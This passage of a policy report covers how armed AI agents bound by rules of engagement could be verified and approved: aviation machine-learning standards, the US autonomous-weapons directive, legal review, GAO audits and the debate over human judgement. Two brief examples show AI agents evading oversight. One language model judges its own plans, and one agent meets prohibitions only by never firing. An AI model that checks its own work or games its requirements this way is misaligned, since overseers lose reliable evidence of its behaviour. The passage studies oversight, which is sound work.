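However, the layers depend on one another, because the rules layer takes facts such as "hostile" from a classifier. Luckcuck recommends arranging the system so that failures in hard-to-verify parts can't affect its overall behaviour. Switching to a trusted backup, as in the ASTM F3269 practice, does this for flight limits. It does less for ROE-01, because the backup would also need to identify who is hostile.

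### Where standards for machine learning stand in late 2026

Aviation has no adopted standard for machine learning that matches DO-178C. The nearest candidate is a joint document from SAE International and EUROCAE, which develops standards for European aviation. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their committee began work in 2019. A first ballot in 2025 brought about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

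The draft addresses the traceability gap with "learning assurance", which means planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process. Developers write requirements for both the data and the model, record how they collected and labelled the data, and test the trained model on data not used in training. They then have to show that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained, since the aircraft's computer may differ from the one in the laboratory.

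The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers during training, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It also stops at level C. Reinforcement learning is left to a second issue, and EUROCAE doesn't expect its study of that gap until June 2027. A policy trained by trial and error would fall outside the first issue even if its developers froze it before use.

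EASA has moved further on guidance than on binding rules:

| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | Systems that assist people or cooperate with them; mainly supervised learning |
| Proposed rules (NPA 2025-07) | Published in November 2025, not adopted | General requirements for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |

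EASA already applies the guidance in its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product. Comments on the proposed rules closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, which will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation, is still to come.

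Proposed Issue 03 is the most relevant to an agent that acts alone because the advanced automation it covers includes operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). The text may change following the consultation, which ended on 12 August 2026. The proposal adds reinforcement learning to the guidance, but this doesn't by itself approve systems that keep learning in service, because developers can freeze a policy after training.

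The FAA has worked from individual cases. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, and the FAA's first approvals will cover only learned AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early project, a small Collins Aerospace neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose it because a mistake would have little effect (it is level D), and they agreed in writing on what evidence the company would have to provide. One of the three authors works for Collins, but the account's claims are modest. The project shows that a regulator can accept a neural network for advice that a pilot is free to ignore.

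The two regulators don't yet agree on what evidence matters most. The FAA worries that the joint standard focuses too much on how developers work and too little on measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The FAA's emphasis seems more useful for ROE, because a commander needs to know how often the classifier mistakes a family car for an attacker, and good documentation of the training process doesn't provide that rate.

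None of these documents, adopted or draft, would yet let a developer certify a learned classifier as the sole means of deciding who is hostile. By the comparison with a passenger, the classifier would need level B or higher. The joint draft excludes that level, EASA will initially refuse it, and neither would lower a component's level merely because it is a small part of a larger system. These limits don't bind armed forces, which have their own approval procedures, but they show what level of assurance civilian experts think the evidence supports.

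### What carries over to rules that change

Several aviation certification practices apply to ROE with little change. Traceability takes the least effort to adopt, and it would let an inquiry link a shot to a rule. Requiring independent verification would rule out the arrangement in Solanki and colleagues' checkpoint experiment, in which each language model judged its own plans. Tool qualification gives developers a reason to ask what would happen if their model checker were wrong.

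Change control matters more for a weapon than for an airliner. EASA's guidance requires an analysis of which evidence is still valid after a change to the computer or software that runs a model, and earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over. An armed force that followed this practice couldn't let a vendor update a language model on the vendor's own schedule.

The certificate itself transfers badly to agents bound by ROE. An aircraft's requirements stay much the same for years, so a regulator can take months to review a change. A commander may change the ROE overnight, and an agent certified under the old rules may then violate the new ones.

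Developers can avoid some repeat verification by deciding in advance what may change. DO-178C lets developers verify some settings separately from the program, provided they have shown that the program handles every permitted value correctly. Map boundaries, time limits and lists of permitted weapons could work this way. If engineers have proved that the agent respects any boundary within 50 kilometres of the gate, a commander can move the boundary within that area without a new proof.

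Engineers could also check whole sets of rules beforehand. The Sanremo handbook gives drafters a numbered list of optional rules. Ten optional rules give 1,024 combinations, averaging five rules each. At two hours per rule, roughly the time the successful fuel check took in the aircraft study, checking every combination would take about 14 months on one computer, or four to five days on a hundred. The checks would cover only the rules on the list.

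The effect of an unforeseen rule change depends largely on whether the new rule is looser or stricter. Suppose the old rule forbids force unless the agent has identified and warned a vehicle, and the new one requires only identification. The new rule allows everything the old one did, so the agent still complies and the old proof still holds, although the agent still won't use force without a warning. If the new rule is stricter, engineers can add the extra prohibition to a shield, which blocks the forbidden shots while they recheck the agent. They would have to verify the shield, and the stricter rule might make the mission fail, as it did for the StarCraft tank.

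Neither adding a formula nor using a shield that only blocks actions can make an agent perform a new duty, such as returning fire. Changing the definition of "hostile" is just as difficult, because it can invalidate the sensor trials as well as the proof. In both cases, the commander can disarm the agent and use it for observation until engineers have repeated the checks, leaving any new duty to soldiers.

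## What must armed forces show before they field such an agent?

Armed forces approve their own weapons, and their rules are less specific than civil aviation standards about what counts as evidence. The main US rules, in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), require testing, legal review and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials, but they don't mention formal proof. British policy and the treaty rule on new weapons contain no known requirement for formal proof either.

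### Which machines the US directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank them first.

The directive bans neither kind. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the previous version did not require a "human in the loop", and the 2023 revision did not add that requirement. At the simulated checkpoint, the rules would work out roughly like this:

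| Machine at the gate | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed; watches vehicles and reports them | No | No |
| Armed; a sentry selects each target | Yes, as semi-autonomous | No |
| Armed; shoots down drones in a sudden attack while an operator can stop it | Yes, as autonomous | No (exempt) |
| Armed; chooses which people to shoot | Yes, as autonomous | Yes, twice |

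The machines in Solanki and colleagues' experiment belong in the first row, but an unarmed agent that wrongly reports a car as hostile can still get the driver killed if a sentry believes it. The second row has a similar weakness, because the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, and its developers avoid the senior review, even if the sentry selects every target the agent recommends.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

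### How much confidence is sufficient?

Every weapon the directive covers must go through "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" as well as realistic testing, whether or not it needs the senior review. Together with training and doctrine, this must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon:

- works as expected against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures;
- completes each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator;
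- is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The limits on time and area are safety properties that a shield can enforce. Proof would be much less useful for the requirement about adaptive enemies, because engineers would have to model tactics that the enemy hasn't invented yet.

The previous version required these measures to "ensure" the same results, and Paul Scharre of CNAS called the new wording softer. It is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will never fail. However, the directive gives no number for "sufficient". One programme could accept a failure rate below one in a thousand, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate, and another could require the three million trials discussed in the previous section. The directive does make the under secretary for research and engineering responsible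 for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

The Department of Defense's directive refers to ROE in its definition of failure. The department wants developers to reduce "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and they include harm to bystanders beyond what the law, the ROE and the commander's intent allow. The definition adds that minimising failure doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", so an agent that obeys every prohibition only because it never fires wouldn't satisfy the directive. The StarCraft tank's defeat under the no-splash rule shows why the department might want that provision.

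Formal methods could supply some of the required evidence. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and, after software changes, identify any new operating states. The directive also refers to a "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move between operating states. Model checkers explore this kind of structure, but a programme may rely on tests and simulations alone.

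Developers must repeat the appropriate checks after each change and show that they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements conflict, because an army could reprogram an agent in an hour and then need days to establish that the correction had not introduced another error.

### What the senior reviewers look for

Three officials must all approve an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

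The first review covers the design and the plans for testing. The design must account for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement by deciding where and for how long to switch the weapon on, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot. The US government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term, so the required level can differ from one weapon or operation to another.

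The second review covers results. The officials must verify that tests have covered realistic conditions, that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, input data and use, and that people can use it in accordance with ROE that are "applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable". This wording gives developers a reason to test an agent against a range of likely rules before a commander chooses among them, as suggested in the previous section.

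A weapon needs a new review when substantial differences in the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside its earlier approval. A change of ROE is not on this list, but a new rule that let the checkpoint agent shoot at motorcycles as well as trucks could change the "intended target sets" enough to require a review. A rule that only moved a boundary by a kilometre probably wouldn't require one.

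The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review. US law now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

Readers disagreed about the effect of the 2023 revision. The Arms Control Association thought it reasonable to conclude that the Pentagon had tightened the requirements by adding its ethical principles. It thought it equally valid to conclude that the Pentagon had made autonomous weapons easier to develop by explaining how to pass the review.

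### Who must be able to explain the agent?

The directive requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Those personnel must be able to explain the technology, but the directive does not clearly require them to explain each shot. An engineer who could describe how a neural network was built might satisfy the requirement without being able to say why the network fired at a particular car.

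One of the department's five ethical principles for AI is that it must be "traceable". Relevant personnel must have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it was developed, and its methods, data and documentation must be auditable. This is broader than traceability in aviation software but less strict. For example, a project could document its training data thoroughly without recording which ROE led to a shot.

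The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives "transparent feedback on system status" and that lets them switch functions on and off. A one-line display of the condition in doubt would provide such feedback, but a less informative display might also comply. An army that wants the full log that investigators need could require it in the contract.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a separate instruction has required developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified since 8 September 2026. People must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and each project must record the models and versions it used. If a language model translated ROE into code for a weapon, somebody would have to check the translation.

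### Legal review and the British policy

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The article doesn't prescribe a method or a standard of testing, so a state may decide whether to ask for a proof. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before the development of a weapon that needs senior approval and a full review before fielding.

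The legal reviewer of a rifle can leave most questions about particular attacks to the soldier who will carry it. An agent that selects its own targets decides some of those questions itself, so its reviewer needs to know how it will behave where it is meant to be used, including how often it mistakes civilians for attackers. (The section on formal logic covers whether software can make the legal judgements at all.) The review tests the weapon against the law, not the ROE, so a weapon can pass and still be unable to follow a commander's rule against firing near a hospital.

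Britain is a party to the protocol. Its defence ministry also has JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI that sets out how staff should apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Those principles require that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that the systems be demonstrably reliable. As under the US directive, the people running each project must decide how deep an explanation "appropriately" requires.

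British defence officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026), which cited the Financial Times. If Britain did so, evidence about how well an agent recognises targets would matter more, because no person would be there to reject a wrong choice.

### Did the Pentagon drop the human-judgement requirement?

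In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo setting out a new AI strategy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

The claim looks wrong as a description of the formal rules. The requirement is in Directive 3000.09, which was still current policy that spring, after the memo came out, and has no known revision since. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, summarised the memo in *Artificial Intelligence* in October. The summary mentions faster adoption, a preference for "objective" models, and the use of models free from vend

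 policies that might limit lawful military uses, but no change to human judgement.

Human Rights Watch has better grounds for concern about how officials will apply the directive. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the memo required the Pentagon's chief AI office to align existing AI policy with it. Under orders to move faster, the Pentagon could keep the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" but accept less human judgement in practice.

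The dispute over vendors' limits became public in February. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, according to Human Rights Watch, and Hegseth directed officials to designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI then accepted a contract allowing "any lawful use". Under such a contract, the vendor's restrictions no longer provide a second safeguard, so the military has to find the problems through its own testing and legal review.

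### What the auditors found

GAO's October report also examined how closely projects follow the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025, including the armed services, and asked each about one AI project. Their answers, as reported by EconoTimes, were mixed:

| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the guidelines | Four said they had none |
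| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three didn't know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps towards them |

The answers about monitoring are the most worrying for an armed agent, because a detector can become less accurate when its surroundings change. Still, a team that has looked for risks and found some may be more careful than one that reports none.

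The sample of ten projects is too small and selective to give a rate for the whole department, as GAO cautioned. Officials knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the real number was higher. The ten projects ranged from target recognition to agentic AI, and the survey relied on officials' accounts of their own work. The survey took place before the January memo, so it can't show what the memo changed.

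In its response, the Air Force complained that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to the website Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Outside engineers can't verify a network's weights, or trace an error to its training data, if the vendor won't share them.

In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the guidelines began as a memo, not as binding rules. But for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires the use of AI to be consistent with the department's plan for carrying out the guidelines. In April 2026, four years after the plan was published, 29 of its 64 parts were unfinished. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026)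 reports that the office running the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts. A council meant to help different services solve such problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage, and the department agreed. In another report, covered in MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, GAO found that the policies for most major weapons programmes largely left out leading companies' testing practices, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds.

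### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 also shortens the approval process for weapons that stop drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

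The ten-day limit starts only once the lawyers have the information, so it doesn't by itself reduce testing. Services can also save time by sharing test results, but those results apply only if the conditions are similar. The memo also allows interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, so troops may use a weapon before the full documentation is ready.

These rules concern machines that attack drones, and the department said the new rules did not change existing ones on using such machines in operations. They would be a poor model for an agent that decides which drivers to shoot. But pressure for speed extends beyond drone defence. Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets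 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners received their first deadlines two months later.

### The UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. One repeats the duty to review new weapons, and another is that risk assessment should be part of designing, testing and deploying them. The principles aren't binding, and none requires a weapon's decisions to be explainable.

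A group of government experts received a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a text. Before the group's March session, Human Rights Watch urged governments to strengthen the draft, which it described as a treaty "banning and regulating" autonomous weapons.

### Should the requirements be looser or stricter?

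Officials who want fewer restrictions cite the need for speed and the behaviour of their enemies. Hegseth said in January that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A British official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". They also have a practical point, because Russian jamming in Ukraine can cut the link between a drone and its operator. A weapon that needs a person to choose each target is then useless, and the troops it was protecting may die.

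This is a good argument for some autonomy, but a weaker one for requiring less evidence. An enemy's indifference to civilian deaths doesn't make a detector more accurate, and an unreliable weapon can also kill the soldiers who use it. Delaying a weapon to test it can be harmful in war, though, so the disagreement is hardest to settle for weapons that troops need immediately.

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to distinguish civilians from combatants and to understand subtle signs of human intention. It adds that their opacity would make it hard to hold operators or developers accountable, and that algorithmic bias could disproportionately harm women, people of color and people with disabilities. The argument about intention is strong for a weapon at a checkpoint, where harmless drivers greatly outnumber attackers, but much weaker for a system that shoots down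 missiles over the sea. Better records could make it easier to hold people accountable, though they wouldn't settle who should answer for an error that nobody could have foreseen.

Others would permit such weapons if the evidence were better. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". In his view, people can exercise proper judgement over a weapon only if they understand its operating limits, which takes rigorous testing and training. Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in September that the Pentagon might be putting adoption ahead of governance, and Reed wants Congress to set clearer standards.

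Their approach would need more people to judge the evidence. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the seven vacant posts in the responsible AI office while it was being reorganised.
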